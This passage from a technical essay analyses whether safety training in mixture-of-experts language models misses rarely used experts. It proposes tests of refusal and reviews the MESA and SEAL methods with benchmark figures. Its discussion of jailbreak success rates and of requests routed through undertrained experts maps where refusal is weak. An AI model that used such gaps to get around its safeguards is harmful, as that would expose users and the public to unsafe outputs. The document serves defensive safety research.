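The relative change d_i measures how far safety training moved the expert, and the gap e_i measures how far apart the two copies ended up. Comparing only the distances moved would miss differences in direction. If both runs move an expert by 0.10%, the gap is zero when they move it in the same direction and about 0.14% when they move it at right angles.

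Two runs on the same harmless data in different orders would also end up some distance apart, and a second control run measures that distance. If the two control runs differ by 0.13%, a gap of 0.14% is hardly evidence that the expert learned anything specific to safety.

Plotting the gap against exposure would test the first step of the coverage hypothesis. If the gap stays at the baseline for experts that received few safety tokens, safety training probably missed them. If the gap is well above the baseline after a few hundred tokens, the optimiser has largely made up for low exposure.

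The best harmless examples would resemble the harmful ones in subject, so that both runs use similar experts. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a suitable source, the WildJailbreak dataset, which includes 50,050 harmful requests and 50,050 harmless ones that share keywords or sensitive topics with unsafe requests. But helpful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so an equal number of examples would give the control run more response tokens. Researchers would have to choose harmless examples with short answers or adjust for the difference.

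The control data must not contain refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed examples with stock refusal phrases from its general instruction data before safety training and kept about 300,000, but a phrase filter misses refusals with unusual wording. The starting checkpoint can also have been trained on refusals. Instella's pre-training data includes instruction-style examples, and if some of those are refusals, the base model has already had a little safety training.

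Comparing published checkpoints cannot replace the control run, because developers mix safety data with other training data. Most of Instella's supervised fine-tuning data comes from a dataset built for Olmo 3, a family of open dense models. Of the 2,268,468 prompts that *Olmo 3* (2025) lists for this dataset, 89,642, or about 4%, come from three safety sources. Liu and colleagues added roughly 658,000 examples of mathematics, programming and science, which lowers the share to about 3%. Nearly all of the data used to fine-tune Instella's base model therefore had nothing to do with refusal. For the same reason, the changes in neuron importance that Zhou and colleagues measured between released checkpoints do not isolate the effect of safety training.

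Researchers should compare 32-bit weights where possible, to avoid the rounding problem described earlier. Even then, the measurement cannot show whether a change affects refusal.

### Refusal when low-exposure experts contribute

The most direct test compares refusal rates on harmful requests that rely on low-exposure experts to different degrees. For a request r, the share of the routed experts' output that comes from experts with an exposure of m or less is

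$$L(r) = \frac{\sum_{x \in r} \; \sum_{i \in S(x),\, n_i \le m} g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert}{\sum_{x \in r} \; \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert}$$

The sums cover all the request's tokens and all layers, and the double bars give the length of an expert's output vector. This measure takes account of the router's weights as well as how often each expert runs. Researchers can then fit a logistic regression to the model's responses:

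$$\log \frac{P(\text{refusal})}{1 - P(\text{refusal})} = a_{s(r)} + b\, L(r)$$

Here s(r) is a group of requests with the same topic, language and difficulty, and each group has its own baseline a. The coefficient b measures how refusal changes within a group as low-exposure experts contribute more. Suppose b is −5 and the model refuses 90% of the requests in a group when L is zero. The model would then refuse about 85% when L is 0.10 and 67% when L is 0.30.

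Matching is essential because language and subject strongly affect routing, and dense models also refuse less often in rarer languages. Difficulty is the hardest property to match. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same requests to a dense model trained on the same safety data. That model has no experts for training to miss, so a request it often answers is difficult for some other reason.

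L should include only the request, because refusals and harmful answers are different texts and use different experts. If instructions for making a poison use low-exposure experts, those experts would run more often when the model complies, even if they started running only after the answer began.

Even with good matching, this is still a correlation. A stronger test would keep the request fixed and change the experts. To study prediction errors, *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) freezes the model's weights and samples alternative sets of experts for the same token, each as large as the set the router would have used. Researchers could study refusal the same way by comparing sets with more or fewer low-exposure experts. As a control, they would also need to swap in the same number of well-exposed experts, because any unusual routing might disturb refusal.

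The comparison groups should also match in other ways. When Siddiky and colleagues compared groups of experts, they ran separate checks that matched the number of experts, their share of the routing and the number chosen from each layer. The last check is important because low-exposure experts may be concentrated in particular layers, such as the early and late layers, where languages differ most. They also labelled answers by hand as refusals, substantive answers or degraded text. Without the third label, a model that produces nonsense under forced routing could appear safe.

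Researchers should choose the requests and define refusal before they see any results. OLMoE refused 34 of 100 harmful requests in tests by Siddiky and colleagues, but gave no harmful answer to 96.6% of the requests used by Potraghloo and colleagues. The two studies used different requests, and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to n independent requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still gives the result at least a 5% chance is

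$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Researchers need 300 requests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in 300 raises this upper limit to about 1.6%.

All 300 requests must use the low-exposure experts. In OLMoE, a 150-token request involves 19,200 expert selections, so many requests will use a low-exposure expert at least once. A request should therefore count only if L exceeds a stated value, such as 0.10. If one harmful request in 1,000 meets that condition, researchers will need about 300,000 unselected harmful requests to find 300 suitable ones on average, and about 330,000 to be 95% sure of finding that many.

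Researchers can avoid judging 300,000 answers by first running the model on each request without generating a response, then testing only the requests with a high L. Finding enough requests is difficult. WildJailbreak has 50,050 plain harmful requests and 82,728 jailbreak versions. If one in 1,000 has a high L, the dataset would supply about 133 suitable requests, enough for a limit of about 2.3%. Any requests that the model saw in training are not held out, and many of the jailbreaks share an aim with a plain request, so they are not fully independent.

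That lack of independence can raise the limit substantially. Suppose the 300 requests are 10 harmful ideas with 30 wordings each, and the correlation between outcomes for wordings of the same idea is 0.5. They then provide about as much information as 19 independent requests, and the limit rises from 1% to about 15%.

Targeted sampling takes fewer resources. Researchers could write requests in rare languages, unusual formats or neglected subjects, and keep those that use low-exposure experts. But the resulting failure rate applies to that collection, not to the requests that users send. If researchers know how likely each request was to enter the sample, they can correct for this by giving more weight to the less likely ones. The search may also favour strange wording that confuses the model for reasons unrelated to exposure, and weighting does not remove that bias.

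A low failure rate on these requests would show that the model handles them safely, but to explain a high one, researchers need to compare it with the rate on matched requests that use well-exposed experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, they need about 2,300 requests in each group. For a difference between 40% and 50%, they need about 390. Jailbreaks that succeed fairly often are therefore more useful for this comparison than plain requests that the model almost always refuses.

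### Restoring earlier versions of experts

Researchers can also take the trained model, replace a group of experts G with their pre-training versions, and measure how much the refusal rate R falls:

$$\Delta_G = R(\text{trained model}) - R(\text{trained model with } G \text{ restored})$$

A large fall means that the changes training made to those experts support refusal. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports such falls after restoring experts that RASA had retrained.

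The test cannot measure how an expert affects refusal if training never changed that expert. Its pre-training version is identical to the current one, so replacing it leaves the model unchanged and Δ is zero, whether the expert pushes the model towards compliance, supports refusal, or has no effect. Expert C in the invented example at the start supports refusal without any safety training, so restoring its pre-training version would show no effect.

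Testing such an expert requires a different replacement. Researchers could switch it off, or replace its output with its average output on harmless text, and measure whether the model refuses more or less often. They could also insert the same expert from a model in which it did process safety data. This last replacement comes closest to showing what safety training would have changed, but an expert trained alongside other weights may not work well in this model.

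Restoring experts to their pre-training versions also undoes what they learned about following instructions, so the model might refuse less often simply because it can no longer process the conversation properly. Using experts from the harmless control run would avoid most of this problem. The comparison group should contain experts whose weights changed by about as much as those of the restored experts, to avoid the weakness in RASA's comparison with random experts.

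A useful extreme case is to replace every routed expert at once. If the model still refuses, the changes that matter must be in attention, the router, the shared experts or other common parts, and gaps in expert coverage are unlikely to matter much. If it stops refusing, refusal depends on changes to at least some of the routed experts, but not necessarily all of them.

### Two training runs with different exposure

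The strongest evidence would come from changing exposure deliberately. Researchers would train copies of one checkpoint on the same safety examples, with ordinary training in one copy and extra exposure for neglected experts in the other. They would repeat the comparison with several random seeds, assigning the seeds to the two methods at random or using the same seed for both halves of a pair. Over J pairs, the estimated effect on refusal is

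$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left( R_j^{\text{balanced}} - R_j^{\text{ordinary}} \right)$$

Researchers should test mainly on requests that use low-exposure experts in the ordinary runs, and should fix the rule for choosing these requests in advance. If the differences across five pairs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. That would be precise enough to detect an effect of 10 points but not one of 1 point.

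It is difficult to change each expert's exposure to safety data without changing anything else. One method is to add a load-balancing loss calculated on that data. In the Instella experiment, however, leaving load balancing on during preference training reduced the overlap between each token's top six experts and those of the earlier checkpoint to 0.42, compared with 0.94 with it off. Accuracy on general benchmarks also fell below that of the earlier checkpoint. If a balanced model refused more or less often, the cause could therefore be the new routing or the general damage rather than the change in exposure.

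Another method doesn't change how the router is trained, but repeats the examples that use neglected experts. The other examples appear less often, which keeps the total number of tokens the same. But if the repeated examples are mostly in Swahili, the attention layers are also trained more on harmful Swahili requests. Better refusal in Swahili could then come from either the experts or the attention layers. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a gain from both would be much more convincing than a gain from one.

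Researchers could reduce both problems by randomising experts within a single training run. They would choose half of the low-exposure experts at random and occasionally add them to the experts that process safety tokens. After training, they would compare requests that use the chosen half with matched requests that use the other half. Both would pass through the same attention layers and router, so a consistent difference would suggest that the experts' training caused it. Adding experts would also change what the rest of the network learns, but that change would affect both groups of requests.

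Whichever method they use, researchers need to confirm that exposure rose, because otherwise finding no effect means little. They also need to test harmless requests to check whether a balanced run refuses more requests of every kind. A result from one model and one dataset may not hold for a model with many more experts or much more safety data.

### What each view predicts

The two views agree about some of these measurements and disagree about others.

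| Measurement | If missed experts make the model less safe | If missed experts matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | New harmful requests often use low-exposure experts | Coverage may be high or low |
| Weight change | Low-exposure experts show little change specific to safety | Any pattern is possible |
| Refusal by contribution | The model refuses less often as low-exposure experts contribute more | Refusal stays about level among matched requests |
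| Restoring all routed experts | Refusal falls sharply | Refusal may survive |
| Two training runs | The balanced run refuses more of the requests that use neglected experts, without more over-refusal | The two runs refuse about equally often |

Low coverage on its own supports neither view, because a model could miss half of its experts and still refuse reliably. High coverage would count against the coverage hypothesis, and so would a large safety-specific change in experts with little exposure, because either result would leave few missed experts to explain the model's failures.

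The decisive results are how refusal changes as low-exposure experts contribute more, and how the training runs compare. If refusal falls as these experts contribute more but balancing exposure does not help, the matching probably left out an important factor, such as a weak harm signal in some languages. If balancing helps only on jailbreaks, missed experts matter mainly when the refusal score is already close to the threshold. This seems the most likely outcome, since removing small contributions affected some models under jailbreaks but had little effect on plain requests. If refusal instead rises as low-exposure experts contribute more, that would suggest that pre-training gave them features that help the rest of the model recognise harm.

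### Where outsiders can run the tests

OLMoE and Instella are good models to start with because their developers released the weights from successive training stages, the data and the training code. The January 2025 version of OLMoE is more suitable than the September 2024 original. Muennighoff and colleagues report that it averaged 94.5 on six safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 65.8 for the original. Preference training then lowered the newer version's average to 91.4, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 90.4. Researchers should therefore measure refusal after every stage rather than assume that it only improves.

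The newer OLMoE follows a post-training recipe called Tülu 3, and *Olmo 3* reuses that recipe's safety prompts, so the three safety sources in *Olmo 3* are a good guide to the safety data for both OLMoE and Instella. Instella has two shared experts in each layer and OLMoE has none, so running the same tests on both could give a first indication of whether it matters less that safety training misses some routed experts when a model also has shared ones. But the models differ in many other ways, and both are small, with 1,664 routed experts in Instella and 1,024 in OLMoE, compared with 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

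When a developer releases the weights but not the safety data, outsiders can record which experts a harmful request uses and switch experts off. If the developer also released the base model, they can measure how much each expert's weights changed. They cannot calculate exposure without the developer's safety data. They could run public safety data through the model instead, but an expert that processes little of the public data may have processed much of the developer's data.

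Outsiders can see a closed model's answers but not its routing, weights or training data. They can find out that it refuses less often in Bengali or when a request takes the form of a programming task, but they cannot tell whether those requests use low-exposure experts.

### What developers could publish

Muennighoff and colleagues published something close to an exposure chart. For selected layers of OLMoE, it shows how often each expert runs on the instruction-tuning data, with a line marking an even share of 12.5%. The chart covers the whole dataset, so an expert that runs on many programming examples but no harmful requests would still look well used. The same method could produce a chart for the safety data alone.

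A developer of a closed model could publish similar figures without releasing weights or data. The most useful would be the distribution of exposure across experts, coverage at several minimum levels of exposure, and coverage weighted by how much each expert is used on a public set of harmful requests. Separate figures for each language, and for requests and responses, would show where coverage is low. The developer could also publish refusal rates for requests with low, medium and high contributions from low-exposure experts, and the number of requests in each group.

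The counts take negligible storage, since a model with 6,144 experts needs only 6,144 counters for each kind of text. The developer should say whether the counts come from the training run or from running the data through the finished model, and whether they include harmless examples.

Publishing which experts had little safety training could help someone look for requests that use them, especially if the model's weights are public. A developer could avoid this by publishing only the distribution of counts and giving the count for each expert to an independent evaluator. The evaluator could check the coverage figures and run the refusal tests on the neglected experts without identifying them publicly.

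## What it costs to spread safety training over more experts

Safety training changes experts that also process ordinary requests, so it can make the model worse at mathematics, programming or other work. Training every expert might therefore do more damage than training only some. MESA, a method by Sun and colleagues, trains a chosen minority of the routed experts, while another method, SEAL, trains only the shared ones.

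### How MESA chooses experts

Sun and colleagues run 500 safety examples and 500 general ones through the model and rank its experts by how often they run on the mixture. They then give each expert a cost:

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + \alpha)\,(100 - f)^2}$$

Here f is the expert's position in the ranking as a percentage, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used. The constant α is 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The training cost is lowest for experts that are used fairly often, slightly higher for the most used, and extremely high for the least used.

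With α = 20, the expert that requires the fewest resources is 20% of the way down the usage ranking. The most used expert requires 1.3 times as many, and the one in the middle 1.5 times. An expert 90% of the way down requires 23 times as many, and one 99% of the way down about 2,150 times.

MESA selects experts by balancing this cost against the existing routing. Before a rescaling step, each expert's score is

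$$P_i \, e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$$

where P_i is how often the expert already runs and ε sets how strongly the existing routing counts. Low usage therefore counts against an expert twice, through P_i and through the cost. MESA trains the 15% of experts with the highest scores in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the top 10% in Qwen3, which is about 614 of 6,144.

The router trains at the same time. On safety data, its target is the original routing with some weight moved from expensive experts to cheap ones. On general text, its target is the original routing. The total loss is

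$$L = L_{\text{safety}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{routing}}$$

L_safety is the usual fine-tuning loss on safe responses, L_routing is the divergence between the router's current choices and its target, and γ sets the strength of the constraint. The general text serves only to keep the routing stable.

Sun and colleagues describe MESA as decentralising safety, but it tests moderate rather than full coverage, because 85–90% of the experts, including nearly all of the least used, get no safety updates.

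### What protects general ability

Sun and colleagues trained the router alone, the experts alone, and the two in combination. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and of correct answers on Math500, a set of hard mathematics problems.

| What training updates | DeepSeek: safe answers | DeepSeek: Math500 | Qwen3: safe answers | Qwen3: Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
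| Nothing | 43.40 | 24.80 | 75.30 | 90.60 |
| Router | 60.20 | 22.60 | 84.40 | 74.60 |
| All experts | 83.00 | 10.80 | 88.45 | 35.40 |
| Selected experts | 76.15 | 22.40 | 92.10 | 43.20 |
| Selected experts and router | 83.05 | 24.00 | 92.40 | 52.00 |
| Full MESA, with the routing constraint | 90.90 | 28.80 | 97.65 | 91.00 |

Training all of DeepSeek's experts nearly doubled its share of safe answers but cut its Math500 score by more than half. Training only the selected experts avoided most of that loss. Selection helped much less in Qwen3, which scored only 43.20 on Math500 with the selected experts trained and 52.00 when the router was trained too. Adding the routing constraint raised the score to 91.00, slightly above the original model's.

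In the larger model, holding the routing steady on general text seems to matter more than choosing the right experts. Routing can drift even when the router is frozen, and the constraint trains the router to undo that drift. This may explain why Qwen3 lost so much when its router did not train at all, but Sun and colleagues did not report how far the routing moved in each version, so the explanation is untested.

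The "all experts" figures may also overstate how much capability a model loses when all its experts are trained. MESA used a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the rate in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the paper does not give the rate for the version that trained all experts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed every weight in Qwen3, including every expert that processed data, and left its Math500 score at 69.20, nearly twice the 35.40 in the table.

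Other training methods show even more clearly that full training need not ruin a model. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, also trained all of Qwen3's weights. It raised safe answers on WildJailbreak to 94.40% and left the Math500 score at 90.20. Its safety score was about three points lower than MESA's, but it scored higher on a programming benchmark (76.00 against 69.40) and a science benchmark (52.02 against 49.49). Learning from its own answers probably disturbs the model's other abilities less.

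Whether the fine-tuning answers include reasoning also matters. Qwen3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96.66 to 65.58 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. When Sun and colleagues used answers with reasoning, at the same learning rate and number of steps, the score was 93.78. However, safe answers on WildJailbreak fell to 62.65%, while the other safety scores stayed high.

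Supervised fine-tuning cut DeepSeek's GSM8K score from 55.95 to about 16, whether or not the data included reasoning. GRPO preserved the model's mathematical ability but barely made it safer. MESA raised the GSM8K score from 55.95 to 66.11 and clearly gave DeepSeek the best combination of safety and ability among the methods tried.

None of these tests measured over-refusal. A MESA-trained model might refuse harmless questions about poisons or computer security, and its mathematics and programming scores would not show it. This is a real possibility, because OLMoE refused many more harmless requests after Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts.

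### Training only rarely used experts

Sun and colleagues also trained the most and least used groups of experts, each on its own. They write that training the experts least used on general text badly damaged general ability, and that training those least used on safety data reduced general ability more than it improved safety. They show the results in a chart but don't give exact figures in the text. Training the least-used experts did make the models safer, in some cases more than training the experts most used on safety data. These experts can therefore learn to support refusal, and the objection to training them is the loss of general ability.

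One table may give figures for this case, but it describes the trained experts as chosen for "maximum activation cost", which is ambiguous. Under MESA's formula, the experts with the highest cost are the least used, but the phrase could also mean the most active ones. The table's other rows suggest that the router was also trained, without the routing constraint. Training this group raised DeepSeek's share of safe answers on WildJailbreak to 70.45% and lowered its Math500 score from 24.80 to 21.60. In Qwen3, the share of safe answers rose to 92.10% and the Math500 score fell to 35.80.

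If these were the least-used experts, training them did much less damage than Sun and colleagues suggest. DeepSeek lost 3.2 points on Math500, compared with 15 when all experts and apparently the router were trained. Qwen3 lost far more, but it also fell to 52.00 when the experts MESA selects were trained without the constraint, so most of the damage was not specific to this group. If these were instead the most-used experts, the paper gives no exact figures for training the least-used ones.

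Sun and colleagues tried five shapes of cost function on Qwen3, including some without the extra cost for the most-used experts. Math500 scores stayed between 90.00 and 91.00, while safety on Strata ranged from 92.50% to 99.00%. All five gave the least-used experts the highest cost, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if MESA favoured those experts.

Caution with such experts is still justified. He et al. measured how often DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts ran on a set of mathematics problems. If routing were even, each expert would run on about 9.4% of tokens. Outside a small group, however, experts ran on less than 2%, and the least used ran on almost none. Some of these experts matter despite their low use, as the earlier pruning results showed.

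### Whether rarely used experts are fragile

Sun and colleagues explain the damage with a theory about curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises when an expert's weights move away from their current values. If training moves the weights of expert i by Δθ_i, they show that the average rise in loss on general text is at most about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert \Delta\theta_i \rVert^2 \; p_i \, \Lambda_i$$

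where p_i is how often the expert runs on general text and Λ_i is its greatest curvature on the tokens where it runs. A rarely used expert has a small p_i, which by itself makes changing it safer. To reach the opposite conclusion, Sun and colleagues assume that curvature grows faster than usage falls:

$$\Lambda_i \propto p_i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The result depends on the value of this γ, which is unrelated to the γ in MESA's loss. For an expert used 100 times less than another, the bound on damage is 10 times higher if γ is 1.5, the same if γ is 1, and 10 times lower if γ is 0.5. The proof assumes that γ is above 1 on the grounds that experts with little data end up in sharp minima, where small changes raise the loss quickly. That is plausible, but it does not imply a value above 1. If curvature rose in inverse proportion to the amount of data, γ would be 1 and usage would not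 affect the bound. The appendices contain no measurements of curvature.

An upper bound also does not show that damage occurs. Suppose an expert runs on one general token in 10,000, and safety training raises the loss by 5 on each of them, which would make those predictions terrible. The average loss on general text would still rise by only 0.0005. Benchmark scores could fall noticeably only if training changed many such experts, they ran much more often on the benchmark than on general text, or the router began to send them more tokens.

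Sun and colleagues address the last possibility with a separate argument that the router must change a great deal before it uses rarely used experts. They derive a minimum change that grows as 1/√p, so an expert 100 times rarer would need at least 10 times as much. This derivation holds only for very small shifts in routing. To raise an expert's router weight from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, with the other scores unchanged, its score must rise by about 4.6. Starting from 1 in a million, it must rise by about 9.2, which is only twice as much for an expert 100 times rarer. Sun and colleagues also derive this slower growth in their appendix, but they treat the 1/√p result as the one that matters.

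Other researchers have measured related quantities without testing the assumption. *MoPEQ* (Chitty-Venkata, Ye and Emani, 2025) compared how often each expert is used with a curvature score for that expert, in models that process images and text. It reports that a highly sensitive expert may rarely run and that a frequently used one may be only moderately sensitive. But the score is the curvature of the size of the expert's weights, not of the model's loss. It depends only on the number and size of the weights, so it doesn't measure any effect on the model's predictions.

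*Less is MoE* (2026) uses a better measure. It scores the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE by empirical Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives each token. This average can approximate curvature when the model predicts the text well. Tokens on which an expert does not run add nothing to its average, so the score roughly corresponds to p_i Λ_i. If the assumption behind MESA is right, rarely used experts should score higher than frequently used ones. Plotting the score against usage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite would test this with little compute.

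Noisy updates could also explain the damage, without any unusual curvature. *HELLoRA* (2026), a study of fine-tuning with small adapters on chosen experts, attributes the harm from adapting rarely used experts to updates based on few, unrepresentative tokens. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) also proposes noise as a hypothesis. At the same budget, it found that adapting the experts most used on a task scored 2 to 2.5 percentage points higher than adapting randomly chosen ones, which are more likely to include rarely used experts. The paper notes that one of its results on OLMoE does not fit the hypothesis.

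The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If rarely used experts are fragile, more safety data will not make them safe to train, but if the problem is noise, giving them many varied examples of the text they normally process should greatly reduce the damage.

### Training only the shared expert

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving every routed expert unchanged. It freezes the original model, attaches adapters only to the shared experts, and trains the adapters with DPO on 41,251 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The adapters amount to 0.06% to 0.25% of the model's parameters.

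The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, as judged by GPT-5-nano, and the model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Plain requests: original → SEAL | Jailbreaks: original → SEAL | General ability: original → SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
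| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

These results are strong evidence that safety training need not reach every expert. DeepSeek-MoE-16B answered about a seventh as many plain harmful requests as before, though none of its routed experts were updated. But the models still answered between 24% and 57.5% of the jailbreaks, so training the shared experts was far from sufficient. A variant called SEAL++, which penalises changes to neurons that already respond differently to harmful and harmless text, performed about the same on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks.

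SEAL caused a small loss of general ability, although the average over five benchmarks slightly understates it. One of the five measures truthfulness, and SEAL raised that score in every model, by as much as 8.4 points in Qwen3.5. In a separate set of per-benchmark results, the largest average loss without the truthfulness benchmark was about 1.2 points, in Qwen1.5-MoE. Like the MESA study, this one did not test over-refusal.

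Meng and colleagues also compared shared and routed experts directly in Qwen1.5-MoE, using SEAL++. Adapting three routed experts per layer takes roughly as many adapter parameters as adapting the shared expert.

| Experts trained | Plain requests answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| 3 routed per layer | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| 10 routed per layer | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 56.5% |
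| Shared and 3 routed per layer | 8.2% | 61.8% |
| Shared and 10 routed per layer | 8.9% | 62.8% |

Training the shared expert alone worked better than training even ten routed experts, with less than a quarter of the parameters. Exposure probably explains much of this, since Meng and colleagues report weaker gradients in the routed experts. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, adding routed experts made the model refuse more plain requests but fewer jailbreaks than training the shared expert alone. Training more experts therefore does not always make a model safer, even when the added experts are among the most active on harmful text.

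SEAL only works in models with shared experts, so it cannot be used on OLMoE, Mixtral or Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its effectiveness also depends on the size of the shared expert, which in Qwen3.5 has 512 neurons, about a tenth as many as in Qwen1.5-MoE. When Meng and colleagues disabled parts of the routed experts in both the original Qwen3.5 and the SEAL version, the SEAL version became less safe than the original. Its refusals evidently still relied on routed experts that SEAL had not trained.

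### Random routing and balanced exposure

Jiang and colleagues have proposed random routing and deliberately balanced exposure during safety training, but no published study appears to have tested either. Studies of other kinds of training give some idea of the likely effects.

*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds random noise to the router's scores. More noise changed more of the selected experts and generally spread use more evenly across experts. But noise mainly helps experts that were already close to being selected. If every score gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an expert whose score is 0.05 below a selected one will overtake it about 47% of the time, while an expert 5 points below almost never will.

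Sampling offers more control. In a study of uncertainty, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) draws experts at random according to the router's weights, with a temperature that sets how random the choice is. If one expert has a weight of 0.2 and another has a weight of one in a million, the first is 200,000 times as likely to be picked on a single draw at a temperature of 1, but only about 450 times as likely at a temperature of 2. The rare expert would then process more safety data, but many of the other selections would also be poorly suited to the input, and training on them could damage the model.

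*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) aims to teach a model to tolerate imperfect routing, and tests this by replacing each token's top experts with ones from the middle of the router's ranking. Although the training was designed for poor routing, it helped the least-used experts less than those with a medium amount of traffic, which improved most. MESA also prefers these medium-traffic experts.

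The evidence on specialisation is mixed. The same study found that experts became more closely tied to particular subjects. However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and found the opposite effect in a small model. Dropout spread tokens over more varied combinations of experts but made the experts less specialised. A developer who randomises routing during safety training should therefore measure general ability as well as refusal. Balancing exposure through the router carries a similar risk, as the Instella experiment showed.

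### What each remedy assumes

The remedies differ mainly in where they assume unsafe answers come from.

| Remedy | Assumed cause of unsafe answers | Experts it leaves untrained |
|---|---|---|
| RASA | Particular experts that run on successful jailbreaks | Those that the training jailbreaks seldom use |
| MESA | Refusal depends on too few experts | 85–90% of routed experts, including nearly all of the least used |
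| SEAL | Refusal depends on which experts the router selects | All routed experts |
| SafeMoE | Later fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests | Any that the original safety training missed |
| Balanced exposure or random routing | Experts that safety data seldom used | Ideally none |

MESA's assumption is weaker than it first appears. Marbut and colleagues found that a few experts in GPT-OSS seemed to specialise in harmful prompts when they looked only at the router's top choice, but most of this concentration disappeared when they counted all four selected experts, and routing entropy was 38% higher. MESA might still work simply because it trains enough frequently used experts to push the refusal score well above the threshold. After MESA training, halving the contribution of DeepSeek's routed experts still left 93.05% safe answers on WildJailbreak, so the model seems to have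 had a wide margin.

Only balanced exposure and random routing assume that the main problem is experts missed by safety training, and they are the only two methods that nobody seems to have tried. The success of MESA and SEAL is evidence against that assumption, but only for the requests in their tests. Both methods could fail on a request in a rare language or an unusual format that uses mostly untrained experts. MESA also trains the router to send harmful requests away from the least-used experts, so its good scores might partly reflect the kind of avoidance that Liang and colleagues warn about.

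Testing a MESA-trained model on harmful requests that still use the untrained experts would show whether it is safe to leave those experts untrained. If the model refuses these requests as reliably as matched requests that use the trained experts, training more experts would risk general ability for little gain in safety. If it refuses them less often, developers could add safety data in the languages and formats of those requests. This should disturb the routing less than forcing the untrained experts to process unfamiliar tokens.
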